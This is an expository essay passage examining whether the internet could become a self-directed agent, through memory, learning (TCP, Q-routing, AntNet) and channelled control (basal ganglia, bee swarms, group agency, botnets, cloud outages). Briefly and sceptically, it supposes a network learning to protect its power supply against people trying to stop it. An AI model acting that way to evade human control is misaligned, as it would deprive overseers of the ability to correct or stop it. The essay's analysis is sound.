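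A search index is a harder case. A search company's programs visit web pages and store what they find, and these records determine which results each query returns. The programs also record how often each page changes and return sooner to those that change often. If two pages look identical today, but one changed every hour last week and the other had not changed for years, the program will visit the first one sooner. This is a persistent memory in the full sense, because the search engine uses a lasting record of its own past visits to choose its next ones. The 2011 Weird Things post was wrong to say that servers supply data only when humans request it, because search programs had long been requesting pages on their own schedules.

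The search engine's memory, however, belongs only to that search engine. Its rivals keep separate indexes, and routers don't use any of them. Similarly, the memory files that some AI agents write for themselves belong only to those agents. The premise that the internet as a whole has no persistent memory therefore holds, even though many systems within it have one.

This also means that the lack of memory isn't independent of the lack of channelled control. The test for memory is whether records guide what the whole does next, and the whole can hardly pass it while it has no course of action for them to guide. It would therefore be wrong to estimate the chance of an agentive internet by multiplying separate chances for memory, learning and control. If some program ever did direct a large part of the network, the records would already exist, and giving the program access to them would be much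 easier than creating them, just as the shop owner needed ten years to collect the recordings but only an afternoon to connect them to the door.

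## Learning: whether the network itself improves from experience

A shop door that stays shut for known thieves has a memory, but it may make the same mistakes for years. It improves only if the results of its past decisions change how it makes later ones. The internet constantly responds to events, and its traffic often flows better afterwards. Whether this counts as learning depends on what changes and for how long.

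### Adjustment, learning and selection

A system adjusts when it responds to present conditions using a fixed rule. A motorised door that pushes harder against a strong wind is adjusting, and the change disappears when the wind drops.

Individual learning has a lasting effect on behavior. Suppose the shop's door sometimes shuts out honest customers because they wear the same kind of hat as a thief. Each time an employee lets one of them in by hand, the door's program gives hats a little less weight. By next winter, it shuts out fewer honest customers because employees corrected its earlier mistakes.

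Selection changes a population. A chain with 500 shops might give every door slightly different settings and, once a year, replace the hundred doors worst at preventing theft with copies of the hundred best. Theft would fall across the chain, although no door changed its behaviour.

We can tell learning from adjustment by putting a system back in a situation it has already met and seeing whether it now does better. This test works in most cases, though an adjustment that hasn't yet faded can look like learning.

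Learning from results is hard when many actions come before one result. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the mistake on move 12. The credit assignment problem is the problem of finding which earlier action, or which part of the system, deserves reinforcement or blame. In a network, both the action and the part responsible are hard to identify. A late packet may have passed through ten routers, each of which forwarded thousands of other packets in the same second, and unrelated senders may have caused the queue that delayed it.

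### Two senders on one link

Congestion control looks like the best evidence that the internet already learns. Millions of computers share its links, and the traffic is usually fairly balanced even though nobody assigns the shares. In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) worked out why simple rules can achieve this. In their model, each sender receives a single bit of information, indicating whether the link is overloaded. The sender doesn't know the link's capacity, how many others are using it or how fast they are sending. They showed that senders will still approach equal and efficient shares, from any starting point, if each adds a fixed amount to its rate when there is no overload and cuts its rate by a fixed proportion when there is one.

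Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round trip. Sender A starts at 80 and sender B at 10. Each adds one packet per round trip and halves its rate when the total exceeds 100.

| Moment | A | B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| First overload, after 6 rounds | 86 | 16 | 102 | 70 |
| After halving | 43 | 8 | 51 | 35 |
| Second overload, 25 rounds later | 68 | 33 | 101 | 35 |
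| After halving | 34 | 16.5 | 50.5 | 17.5 |
| Third overload, 25 rounds later | 59 | 41.5 | 100.5 | 17.5 |
| After halving | 29.5 | 20.75 | 50.25 | 8.75 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves it:

(a + 1) − (b + 1) = a − b

a/2 − b/2 = (a − b)/2

After n overloads the gap is therefore 70/2ⁿ packets, so it falls below one packet after the seventh. If a round trip takes a tenth of a second, the two senders reach that point in about 16 seconds.

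Other rules that look just as sensible fail. If both senders subtracted a fixed amount at each overload, the gap would stay at 70. If they multiplied their rates both when speeding up and when slowing down, A would always send eight times as much as B. Chiu and Jain measured fairness among n senders with the index

F = (Σxᵢ)² / (n Σxᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the rate of sender i. The index is 1 when all rates are equal and 1/n when one sender has everything. In the example it rises from 0.62 at the start to 0.68 at the first overload and 0.97 at the third. Halving every rate doesn't change the index, so by this measure the senders become more equal while they are speeding up.

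According to *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms* (Gorinsky and Vin, 2002), the internet's main transport protocol, TCP, behaves much like Chiu and Jain's rule when it is avoiding congestion, but the assumption that all senders get the same signal is unrealistic. If only B lost packets at the first overload, A's rate would become 86 and B's would become 8, widening the gap to 78. If only A lost packets, A's rate would become 43 and B's would become 16. The second outcome is more likely because a fast sender has more packets to lose, so shares still tend to even out.

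The senders reach a good division that nobody gave them, but they don't retain it. A sender that had learned the link's capacity, and that one other sender was using it, would stop at 50. These two keep speeding up until they overload the link, so they hit the same limit about every 25 rounds for as long as they are connected. If they disconnect and a new pair starts at 80 and 10, the first overload will again come after six rounds, no matter how many times this is repeated. Engineers made the lasting improvement when they changed TCP after severe congestion in 1986 had slowed parts of the network almost to a standstill.

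There is a modest exception. Some computers save what they measured during a closed connection and use it to start the next connection to the same address. Touch, Welzl and Islam, in *TCP Control Block Interdependence*, list what can carry over, including the round-trip time and the earlier sending limits. One way to combine old and new measurements is a weighted average:

new saved value = (1 − α) × old saved value + α × latest value

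If α is 0.25, the saved limit is 40 packets and the latest limit is 80, the new saved limit is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50. The next connection can then start from a better guess, so this passes the test for learning. The learning is limited, however, because the saved values affect only how a connection begins. They can also mislead if the address now belongs to another machine or the route has changed. Touch and colleagues cite studies in which sharing one of these values between short connections made individual connections slower. Each computer also learns only about the places it has contacted, and other computers don't benefit from its experience.

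### Routers that learn from delays

Researchers have built networks that learn more than this, at least in simulation. In 1994, Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, described Q-routing, in which every router learns from delays. Each router keeps a table of estimates Q(d, y), the time a packet will take to reach destination d if it goes through neighbour y. The router sends each packet to the neighbour with the lowest estimate. That neighbour immediately replies with its own best estimate of the remaining time, and the first router corrects its table:

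ΔQ(d, y) = η × (q + s + t − Q(d, y))

Here q is the time the packet waited in the router's queue, s is the time it took to cross the link, t is the neighbour's estimate of the remaining time, and η is a learning rate, usually 0.5. Suppose a router's estimate through one neighbour is 20 units. A packet waits 6 units and crosses in 1, and the neighbour estimates another 23, so the total is 30. The correction is 0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5, and the new estimate is 25. If the estimate through another neighbour is 22, the next packet will go to that neighbour instead.

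This addresses the credit assignment problem. Each router evaluates its own choice using its neighbour's estimate, so it doesn't have to wait for a packet to arrive and then work out which router delayed it. Better estimates spread backwards from the destination, one router at a time.

Boyan and Littman compared Q-routing with fixed shortest paths on an irregular grid of 36 nodes. When traffic was light, the learning routers did badly at first and then about as well as the fixed ones. When traffic was heavy, the shortest paths failed because two central nodes, which lay on 570 and 573 of the network's 1,260 routes, became jammed. The learning routers sent some packets on a longer route across the top of the grid, so the network could carry a considerably higher load before becoming congested. Q-routing also sustained higher loads on the other networks they tried, including a 116-node telephone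 network.

It adapted quickly when they cut links or raised the load, but not when they lowered the load again. Routers kept using unnecessary detours and never fully returned to the shortest paths, because a router corrects its delay estimate only for the neighbour it uses. If it overestimates the delay on a good route, it avoids that route and never corrects the estimate. A network that had been through a busy period therefore behaved differently from one that had not, even under the same light traffic. By the test of the previous section, this is a kind of memory, though an unhelpful one at that point.

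Learning algorithms usually avoid such traps by sometimes trying an option that looks worse. This causes problems in a network because packets sent the wrong way lengthen the queues, which changes the delays that the other routers are learning. Boyan and Littman had each router request estimates from all its neighbours before every decision. This removed the unnecessary detours in light traffic. In heavy traffic, most of the packet flow across the grid kept switching between the central route and the upper one, and delivery was slower than with ordinary Q-routing.

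Another of their experiments shows how shallow the learning was. They made traffic alternate between two patterns, one running between the top and bottom of the grid and the other between left and right. After each change, the routers sent traffic inefficiently for a short time before adapting. They had to relearn each pattern when it returned because, in Q-routing, a router's new information about a destination overwrites the old.

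### Test packets that leave a trail

*AntNet* (Di Caro and Dorigo 2011, first published in 1998) takes a different approach, modelled on ants that lay scent trails. Every 0.3 seconds, each node sends a small test packet, or "ant", to a random destination, favouring those that receive a lot of traffic. The ant waits in the same queues as ordinary data and records when it reaches each node. At its destination it passes this record to a second ant, which travels back along the same route with priority and updates the routing table at each node.

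These tables hold probabilities. If an ant returns from neighbour f with a good time, the node changes the probability of choosing f, and of choosing each other neighbour n, as follows:

P(f) ← P(f) + r × (1 − P(f))

P(n) ← P(n) − r × P(n)

The reward r lies between 0 and 1. If three neighbours have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an ant comes back from the second with a reward of 0.2, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.44 and 0.16. Ordinary packets also choose their routes by these probabilities, so traffic spreads over several good paths instead of all taking the best one.

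Di Caro and Dorigo discuss credit assignment. The best possible trip time depends on how busy the whole network is, and no node has that information, so each node compares the ant's time with recent times to the same destination. A slow trip can therefore earn a high reward when the whole network is slow. The method also judges each node only by the part of the trip that came after it, so earlier delays don't count against that node. Even when Di Caro and Dorigo gave every trip the same reward, the system did moderately well, because ants on quick routes return more often and so reinforce those routes more.

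They tested AntNet in simulation against five other routing methods, including Q-routing, and against an idealised method that had information about every queue. On an eight-node network, where one stream of traffic was too large for any single path, AntNet spread it over three paths and delivered almost all of it. The best competing method delivered about 15 per cent less. On a 14-node model of an American backbone, under evenly spread traffic, two older methods delivered about 10 per cent more data than AntNet, but with delays about 50 per cent longer. AntNet's advantage was clearest on a 57-node model of a Japanese corporate backbone, where most of the methods delivered similar amounts of data but AntNet's delays were about a tenth of those of the competing methods. The ants never used more than half a per cent of the network's capacity. The paper's abstract claims superior performance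 in every condition, which is true of delay but not of the amount of data delivered.

The ants learn nothing lasting, since each pair disappears after its journey. What they found stays in the tables of many nodes, none of which holds all of it. AntNet thus learns without a central part, which shows that routers can, in principle, meet the learning condition together. *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Routing* goes further in one respect, because its routers all learn from a single measure of the whole network's performance, a score based on average delivery time that they receive at intervals. This makes credit assignment harder, since a router gets the same score whether it helped or not.

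### Why the internet kept its simpler rules

None of these methods came into general use on the internet. *Machine Learning-Enhanced Routing Protocols* describes the internet's main routing protocols as static and tests Q-learning as an alternative. "Static" means that the method for choosing routes is fixed, although routers do replace routes that fail. The experiments suggest several likely reasons why the learning methods were not adopted.

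Cleverer routing brings little benefit most of the time. Di Caro and Dorigo found that all the methods they compared performed about equally well under light loads, and they advised owners of permanently overloaded networks to install more and faster lines. An operator that can afford spare capacity therefore has little need for a cleverer routing method.

Routing that adapts to traffic can also be unstable. If many routers discover at the same time that a link is free, they may all send traffic there and jam it. The ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, had this problem in the 1980s when it chose routes by measured delay, and its engineers had to make the method less sensitive. Fixed rules waste some capacity, but engineers can predict their effects and trace faults.

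The simulations left out the problem of ownership. AntNet needs every node on a route to carry ants, record accurate travel times and act on the results. On the internet, those nodes may belong to competing companies, whose contracts already determine many of the routes. A company could much more easily use a learning method inside its own network, but that would not make the internet as a whole learn.

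It is also unclear how much the internet would gain from adaptive routing. The AntNet simulations had no proper congestion control and no broken links, and their version of a standard protocol lacked the adjustments that operators make by hand when they know where traffic is heavy. On the real internet, senders already slow down when the network is congested, and operators learn from past traffic data.

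### Links that strengthen with use

The web could also learn, in principle, from what its readers do. In 1996, Heylighen and Bollen proposed that links between pages should grow stronger with use, as connections between nerve cells are thought to. Their method had three rules. When a reader follows a link from page A to page B, that link gains strength. The reverse link, from B to A, gains a little too. If the reader goes on to C, a direct link from A to C gains strength, so that later readers can skip B. The third rule is a simple form of credit assignment, because it strengthens a link based on where the reader ended up.

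They tried it on a small web with a page for each of 150 common English nouns and links that were random at first. Volunteers chose whichever word on a list seemed most closely related to the current one. Over thousands of choices, the strongest links came to connect words that people associate with each other, although nobody had designed that arrangement. The web had improved from experience in a lasting way. But the volunteers made the judgements, and the rules could only accumulate them.

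The public web never worked like this, probably because each page's author controls its links and no common system collected readers' clicks. Anyone could also have strengthened links to their own pages by clicking them repeatedly. Companies got much of the benefit by recording clicks on their own sites and using them to decide what to show next.

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, products or posts people see, now fully meet the definition of individual learning, and they do so on an enormous scale. A typical one predicts how long a viewer will watch each of several thousand videos and shows the twenty with the highest predictions. It then compares its predictions with what the viewer did and adjusts its internal numbers, which changes what it shows other viewers the next day.

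The company also learns, separately from the program. Its staff try different versions of the program on different groups of viewers and keep whichever earns more. Kenton and colleagues identify agents by looking at what adapts when the effects of an action change, and this test distinguishes the company from the program. If long viewing stopped bringing in advertising money, the program would keep recommending videos that people watch for a long time, because it adapts to viewers. The company would notice the lost income and give the program a different target.

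Neither loop belongs to the internet. Routers forward a recommended video as they forward any other, and what one company learns doesn't improve a rival's choices unless the rival copies it. Two video sites competing for the same viewer may both get better at holding her attention, but nothing in the network measures whether the combined result is better or worse for the network.

Even the company has trouble learning which recommendations keep its subscribers. When a subscriber leaves after three months, any of several thousand recommendations may have been to blame, or none of them. Companies therefore tend to train on quick signals such as clicks and minutes watched, which are easy to connect with a particular recommendation. If a company can't identify the cause with so much data about a single subscriber, it would be far harder for a network to learn from its effects on the whole world.

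### Does learning have to come from selection?

These systems learn because somebody built them to. A network that began learning unaided would need another source for that ability, and several sceptics think there isn't one. Carroll told Slate that brains reached their present form through millions of generations of natural selection, and that he saw nothing comparable acting on the internet. Dennett doubted, for similar reasons, that a network built for other purposes would happen to share a brain's architecture. In an essay for Edge, the computer scientist David Gelernter named two conditions behind human thought, a supply of endless small variations and a test of each by "survival or death". He argued that neither holds on the internet, and compared expecting intelligence to emerge there to pressing the accelerator of a car that has no motor.

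All three were discussing consciousness or intelligence, but their argument applies equally to learning, which animals also acquired through selection. Its strongest point is that there is only one internet, and it has no offspring. Selection needs a population whose members differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of successors.

Parts of the internet face something like selection. Programs vary, people copy those that work, and the rest fall out of use. This makes the parts better at spreading, but it may not improve the internet as a whole and can even harm it. For example, a computer virus that is good at infecting machines becomes more common even if it damages the network.

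Work on ecosystems suggests that the sceptics' premise is too strong. Power, Watson, Szathmáry and colleagues (2015) argued in *What Can Ecosystems Learn?* that an ecosystem can form a memory of its past, although it doesn't reproduce either and few biologists think that selection acts on whole ecosystems. In their model, species affect each other's growth, and natural selection acting on individuals slowly changes the strength of these effects. The effects change most between species that are common at the same time, because those species meet. This has the same form as a well-known rule for learning in brains, in which connections strengthen between nerve cells that are active together.

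A simplified version shows how a memory can result. Four species, A to D, live in a place where A and B are common in wet years and C and D in dry years. Write +1 for a common species and −1 for a rare one, and let each kind of year add the product of two species' values to the link between them. A and B then have a link of (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = +2, as do C and D, while every other pair has a link of −2. Suppose that disease makes B rare in a wet year, so the values are now +1, −1, −1 and −1. The others' combined effect on B is

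(2 × 1) + (−2 × −1) + (−2 × −1) = 6

This is positive, so B recovers. The same calculation gives +2 for A, which stays common, and −2 for both C and D, which stay rare. The ecosystem has recovered its full wet-year state from a partial version, although selection never favoured ecosystems that could do this.

This is a good reply to the claim that a whole can't learn unless selection has acted on it as a whole. It gives less support to the idea that the internet could become an agent. The ecosystem returns to states that were common in the past, whether or not they were good for it, so it does not learn from success and failure. The model also needs links that change through the parts' own interactions. The internet's links change in a slightly similar way. Two networks that exchange a lot of traffic can save money by connecting directly, so the internet's present layout partly reflects past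 traffic. But managers decide to make those connections, so this is learning by the internet together with the companies that run it, and hardly by the machinery alone.

### How much learning self-direction would take

Learning to avoid a jammed link is a much narrower ability than learning to cope with an unfamiliar world. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), the neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka call the broader ability unlimited associative learning. "Unlimited" means that an animal can form far more associations than it will ever need, including ones that no ancestor formed. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose this ability as a sign that an animal has reached the simplest form of consciousness, and they find it in most vertebrates, some insects and other arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives.

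Such an animal can learn about a combination of signals separately from its parts. It can learn in chains, so that if a smell comes to predict a sound that already predicts danger, the animal will avoid the smell. It can connect events separated in time, and it can revise whether it treats something as good or bad.

Bacteria survive without such learning, but a network that people were trying to stop would probably need it. A network that learned in this way to protect its power supply would have to discover that power cuts tend to follow heat during a public holiday, but not heat or a holiday alone, and move its work elsewhere in advance. It would then have to respond to a forecast of heat before any heat arrived. After the power company replaced its equipment, the network would have to stop treating hot holidays as dangerous.

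Q-routing falls far short of this. A router in Boyan and Littman's grid has 35 possible destinations and at most four neighbours, so it learns at most 140 numbers, each with a meaning fixed in advance. Boyan and Littman tried replacing this table of numbers with a small neural network that could take account of queue length and the time of day. That would have let a router learn about combinations of signals, but the results were inconclusive. Neural networks have improved greatly since then, and combining many signals is no longer the main obstacle.

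A larger obstacle is that this kind of learning needs something that counts as good or bad for the whole system, as pain and hunger do for an animal. The routers that learn from a network-wide score share a standard of success, which their designers chose. But the network has no more at stake in that score than a chess program has in its game, and slow delivery harms only the people waiting for their packets.

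## Control: how many parts come to act as one

An animal may have learned where berries grow, where the stream is and which shadow means a hawk, but it can move in only one direction at a time. Unless something turns its competing impulses into a single movement, its memory and learning are of little use. For the same reason, a network would need channelled control to act on its own goals.

### One body and several impulses

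*The basal ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) describes a selection problem that arises whenever two or more systems need the same limited resource at the same time. Its example is a simple animal that can feed, drink or escape, and that needs the same muscles for all three. Each behaviour has a level of urgency, or "salience", which depends on the animal's surroundings, such as food in view, and on its internal state, such as its energy reserves. The most urgent behaviour gets exclusive use of the muscles.

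The animal also needs some persistence. Suppose its hunger is 10 and its thirst is 9, and each mouthful of food lowers its hunger by 2. After one mouthful thirst is the stronger need, so the animal walks to the stream, takes a sip, and walks back to the food. Redgrave and colleagues call this "dithering". If the need the animal is already acting on gets a bonus of 4, it takes three mouthfuls before it leaves. A good selector also chooses quickly between closely matched behaviours and keeps the rejected ones from interfering with the movements of the chosen one.

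Behaviours that use separate resources don't compete. A person can walk and chew gum at the same time, with the legs and jaw working separately. But some higher level of control still has to rule out bad combinations, such as walking forwards while looking backwards.

A nervous system can choose between behaviours in at least two ways. Each behaviour can suppress every other one directly, which takes n(n − 1) connections for n behaviours. Or each can have one connection to a central switch and one back, which takes 2n. Ten behaviours would need 90 connections the first way and 20 the second. Redgrave and colleagues argue that needing fewer connections helps to explain why vertebrates have the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that hold movements back and release the chosen one. Researchers still dispute whether the basal ganglia work as a central switch. The textbook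 *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* favours the view that they only strengthen or weaken several possible actions, and that the final selection happens elsewhere. Even a brain may therefore have no single part that chooses its actions.

An experiment with a small robot shows what happens when selection fails. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) describes a task modelled on a hungry rat's behaviour. The robot had to leave the safety of the walls, pick up foil-covered cylinders and carry them to a lit corner. A computer model of the basal ganglia chose among five actions, and the researchers varied its level of simulated dopamine, the chemical that affects how readily real basal ganglia release movements. At low levels the robot slowed down and sometimes couldn't start moving. At high levels, pieces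 of the rejected actions distorted the chosen one. The robot's wheels, sensors and drives stayed the same throughout, so a machine can have every other part of an agent and still fail to act as a single agent.

### Who decides what on the internet

According to a count posted in October 2026 to *routing-wg*, a RIPE mailing list for network operators, the internet's routing tables contained 79,532 separately run networks. Of these, 11,176 carried traffic for other networks, and the rest announced only their own addresses.

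Suppose a student in Leeds messages a friend in Tokyo. Her university's routers select which of its two providers will carry the packets. That provider selects the next network, and so on until the packets arrive. Nobody chooses the whole path, and the friend's reply may take a different one. The decisions are divided roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to send anything | The student, or a program on her computer |
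| How fast to send it | Software on her computer |
| Which network carries it next | Each network in turn, by its own operator's rules |
| Which addresses a network may use | A regional registry run by people |
| What format the packets have | Standards groups, then every manufacturer and operator that adopts the standard |

*BGP in 2025* (2026), a review by APNIC, the internet registry for Asia and the Pacific, points out that no routing table is authoritative for the whole internet, because each network chooses only among the routes its neighbours announce to it. The totals that different observers record vary by about 50,000 routes.

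The routing protocol does not restrain operators either. An operator can steer its incoming traffic by splitting its addresses into smaller blocks and announcing each one separately. This may save the operator money, but every extra block takes up space in other networks' routers. By January 2026 the main routing table had about 1,050,000 entries. In November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture replaced 3,122 of its own entries with 23, but it could not make other networks do the same. APNIC compares the situation to a tragedy of the commons and says the system relies heavily on "enlightened self-interest".

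Security improvements spread in the same piecemeal way. Operators can now publish a signed record of the providers they use, which helps others recognise false routes. The number of networks with such a record rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, but a report to NANOG (2026), the North American operators' group, put the share of networks taking part at about 0.5 per cent.

As the internet has grown, it has become worse at acting as a whole, and in this respect it has moved further from channelled control. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET, which then joined a few hundred computers, replaced its old protocol with the one the internet still uses. The US Department of Defense paid for the network and could set a date for the switch. Engineers published a successor to today's address system in the 1990s, but large parts of the internet still haven't adopted it because nobody has the authority to set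 a deadline.

An animal has only one set of muscles, so it stops eating when it runs from a hawk. The internet has no equivalent limit. One network can expand while another shuts down, and millions of incompatible plans can be carried out side by side, so nothing forces the internet to settle on one. Staying connected when a cable breaks might seem like something the internet does as a whole, but traffic moves to another cable without anything elsewhere stopping to help.

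### How a swarm settles on one home

Honeybees are the best evidence that agents don't always need a central controller. If they did, the internet's design would rule out agency from the start, and its lack of a common course of action would prove little.

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the old queen and hang in a cluster nearby. Over the next few days several hundred of the oldest bees, called scouts, search for a new home. A scout that finds a good hollow returns and performs a waggle dance that shows the direction and distance of the site. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too. The queen plays no part in the choice.

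Honeybee swarms are good at choosing the best nest site. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested them with a set of nest boxes, only one of which was high quality. Smithsonian's *The Secret Life of Bees* describes a similar experiment with five boxes, in which the swarms picked the good one in 80 per cent of trials, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

Recruitment alone doesn't explain how the swarm avoids splitting between two good sites. Seeley and five colleagues (2011) found that scouts also stop each other's dances. A scout butts her head against a dancer and gives a vibrating signal that lasts about a fifth of a second. One signal seldom has an immediate effect, but the effects add up, and dancers in the study stopped on average 36 seconds after the first signal.

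To find out which scouts were silencing which dancers, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nest holes and offered each a choice of two identical boxes. They marked scouts that visited one box with pink paint and scouts that visited the other with yellow. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked with the other colour and 24 from scouts marked with their own. Before the decision, 66 per cent of dancers in these swarms received at least one stop signal, compared with 26 per cent in two further swarms offered only one box.

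A simplified example shows how this can break a tie. Suppose 70 scouts favour site A and 50 favour site B, and that meetings between the two camps silence ten dancers on each side. That leaves 60 and 40. If the 20 silenced scouts then join the camps in proportion to their size, 12 go to A and 8 to B:

70 − 10 + 12 = 72

50 − 10 + 8 = 48

Both camps lost ten scouts, but A's lead has grown from 20 to 24 because ten was a larger share of the smaller camp. Scouts that find sites on their own work against this by adding to both camps equally, so the stop signals have to be frequent enough to outweigh their effect.

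Seeley and colleagues found such a threshold in their mathematical model. Below it, a swarm choosing between two equal sites stays deadlocked permanently. Above it, the swarm settles on one of them at random, or on the better site if the difference in quality is large enough. The experiments fit the model, but nobody tested whether a real swarm gets stuck when its bees are prevented from giving stop signals.

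The swarm finishes deciding when enough scouts are at one site together. They then return and make a high piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Seeley tested this quorum by offering four swarms either a single box or five identical boxes close together. The five boxes spread the scouts out, so no box gathered many quickly, and the swarms took much longer to start piping and to leave. Once piping begins, scouts give stop signals to dancers for both sites. In the two-box experiment, dancers then received 185 signals from scouts of the other colour and 210 from scouts of their own. This seems to end recruitment so that every scout is present when the swarm flies.

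A swarm can compare its options, suppress the losing ones and commit to one without any bee having to understand the process. *Hive Minded*, a study of foraging, concludes that bees which gave stop signals after food quality changed probably had no individual knowledge of the change.

Swarms also don't need to connect every part to every other. If the internet's 79,532 networks had to suppress each other directly, as in the distributed brain circuit, they would need about 6.3 billion connections. Scouts have no fixed connections and affect whichever dancers they meet. So neither the lack of a centre nor the number of parts prevents the internet from acting as one.

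The internet lacks the other conditions that help a swarm agree on one site. Scouts all have the same problem, since a swarm with one queen can't live in two places, and their dances rate every site on the same scale. Networks on the internet have different problems and different measures of success. When two of them choose different routes to Tokyo, neither has any reason to make the other stop.

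### Three votes and a contradiction

Human groups usually have to settle more than one question, and their answers must be consistent. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use a voting problem called the discursive dilemma to explain how a group can form a view of its own.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora own an orchard together. They agree to build a cold store if apple prices will be higher in winter and the store will be cheap to run, but not otherwise. With W for the first condition, C for the second and B for building, their rule is

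B ↔ (W and C)

They then vote.

| | Higher winter prices? | Cheap to run? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each owner is consistent, but the majority is not, because it accepts both conditions and the rule but rejects what follows from them. If the business tried to act on all three majority votes, it would tell its bank that the store was a sound investment and tell its builder not to start work.

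The dilemma isn't rare. If three voters each toss a coin for each condition, six of the 64 equally likely combinations produce it, or about 9 per cent. In a very large group that voted this way, the figure would approach 25 per cent. Real voters don't vote at random, and people who discuss a question often come to agree, so these figures only show that a larger group doesn't make the problem easier.

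The owners can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the two conditions and letting the rule decide whether to build. The business will then build, although two of its three owners think it shouldn't. Or they can vote only on whether to build, in which case the business won't build and the owners will have no agreed reason for refusing. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on connected questions if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, gives all members equal influence and treats all questions alike. A group that wants to be consistent has to give up one of these requirements, usually by letting some of its judgements settle others.

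List and Pettit conclude that a group with such a procedure can be an agent in its own right. The business involves only three people and a rule, but its decision depends on how the rule combines their views. The same three people with the same opinions will build under one procedure and not under the other, so nobody could work out what the business will do by counting the owners who favour building. The owners' individual goals can still affect the decision. Ben could get the result he wants by pretending to expect low winter prices, because the business would then reject the first condition and build nothing.

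Large companies have channelled control in this sense. Boards vote, budgets commit money, managers stop projects that conflict with the plan, and a contract still binds the company after everyone who signed it has left. A company needs records to do this, because it can't keep its decisions consistent over ten years without access to the old ones. Many such companies run parts of the internet, so there are many group agents around the network.

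The internet itself has no procedure for noticing or removing a contradiction. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing a false route to its addresses. The company's provider passed the announcement on, and many networks around the world began sending YouTube's visitors to Pakistan. Competing claims about the same addresses circulated for about two hours. The false one disappeared because engineers at YouTube and the provider intervened, each for their own company's reasons. Standards groups can agree on what to recommend, but they can't make an operator comply.

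### One command and somebody else's goals

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed ways in which "group minds" made of people and computers could differ. These include whether the group forms from the top down or the bottom up, how broad its goals are, what motivates its members, how long it lasts, how quickly it can change its goals and tactics, and how it is governed. His examples of governance were emergent order, democracy, a charismatic leader, a commercial service and "puppetry", in which another group controls the whole from outside.

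A botnet is a collection of machines that somebody controls like puppets, having infected them with software that obeys commands sent over the internet. The owners usually don't know. The operator may use the botnet to send junk mail or to flood a website with more requests than it can answer. Some botnets receive commands from a few central servers, while others pass them from machine to machine, which makes them harder to shut down. Either way, thousands of computers in different countries can begin the same action within minutes, and no ordinary part of the internet comes closer to acting as one.

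But the goals come from the operator. In January 2021 police forces from several countries seized the servers that controlled a large botnet called Emotet. They used the botnet's own update system to send the infected machines a program that removed Emotet that April. The machines ran it just as they had run the criminals' programs. An agent with an interest in its own survival would have had some reason to refuse.

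The comparison below applies some of Vinge's features to four systems. The classifications are inferences and do not come from his list.

| Feature | Bee swarm | Company | Botnet | The internet's machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A good home | Broad, and revised by owners and managers | Whatever the operator orders | None for the whole |
| What settles a course of action | Dances, stop signals and a quorum | Votes, budgets and managers | The operator's command | Nothing beyond local rules |
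| Time to change course | Hours or days | Weeks to years | Minutes | No common course to change |
| Main source of unity | A shared need | Rules and contracts | Infection | Common protocols |

A system can therefore have very strong channelled control and no self-direction. To an outside observer, a million machines suddenly acting together is better evidence that someone is operating them than that the network has a mind.

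### When everything depends on one part

The cloud outages of 2025 seem to suggest that the internet has a centre. Many websites and apps now run in data centres owned by cloud companies, which rent out computing and storage.

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted services around the world, including Snapchat, Signal and several banks. Two copies of a program that kept a directory of addresses up to date had interfered with each other. One overwrote a new list with an old one, and the other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the directory with no address for an important database in Virginia. Engineers had to repair the damage because the software could not. The failures that followed took most of the day to clear.

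Four weeks later Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and speeds up their delivery, also had a failure. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that the company regularly sends to machines across its network. The file was larger than the machines' software allowed, and the software crashed. Visitors to X, ChatGPT and many other sites saw error messages.

These failures show that many services depend on the same few parts. Routing data also support this. APNIC found that the average number of networks on a route fell again in 2025, and described the internet's layout as increasingly central. But a system can depend on a part without being directed by it. A person will collapse if her heart stops, but her heart doesn't determine whether she walks to the shop or the station. To direct a system, a part must be able to bring about different courses of action and select among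 them according to what they would achieve. Amazon's directory could only work or fail, and its failure stopped thousands of businesses without directing them toward any common action.

Egypt has had both kinds of disruption. In January 2011, during mass protests, the government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect in order to hinder the protesters. Most Egyptian routes disappeared from the world's routing tables in less than an hour, and the government restored the connections five days later. In July 2025, a fire broke out in the Ramses Central building in Cairo, a major telecommunications hub. Four people died, internet and telephone services failed, and the stock exchange suspended trading. Egypt's networks depended on both the government's permission and the building, but only the government used its control to get a result it had chosen.

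Shared dependence still matters, because anyone who can direct a part that many others depend on gains power over them. Cloudflare sends its file to every machine so that they all respond quickly to new attacks. The crash was a mistake, but it spread through a system of central control that lets a single company change the behaviour of machines in hundreds of cities within minutes.

### Control in the parts

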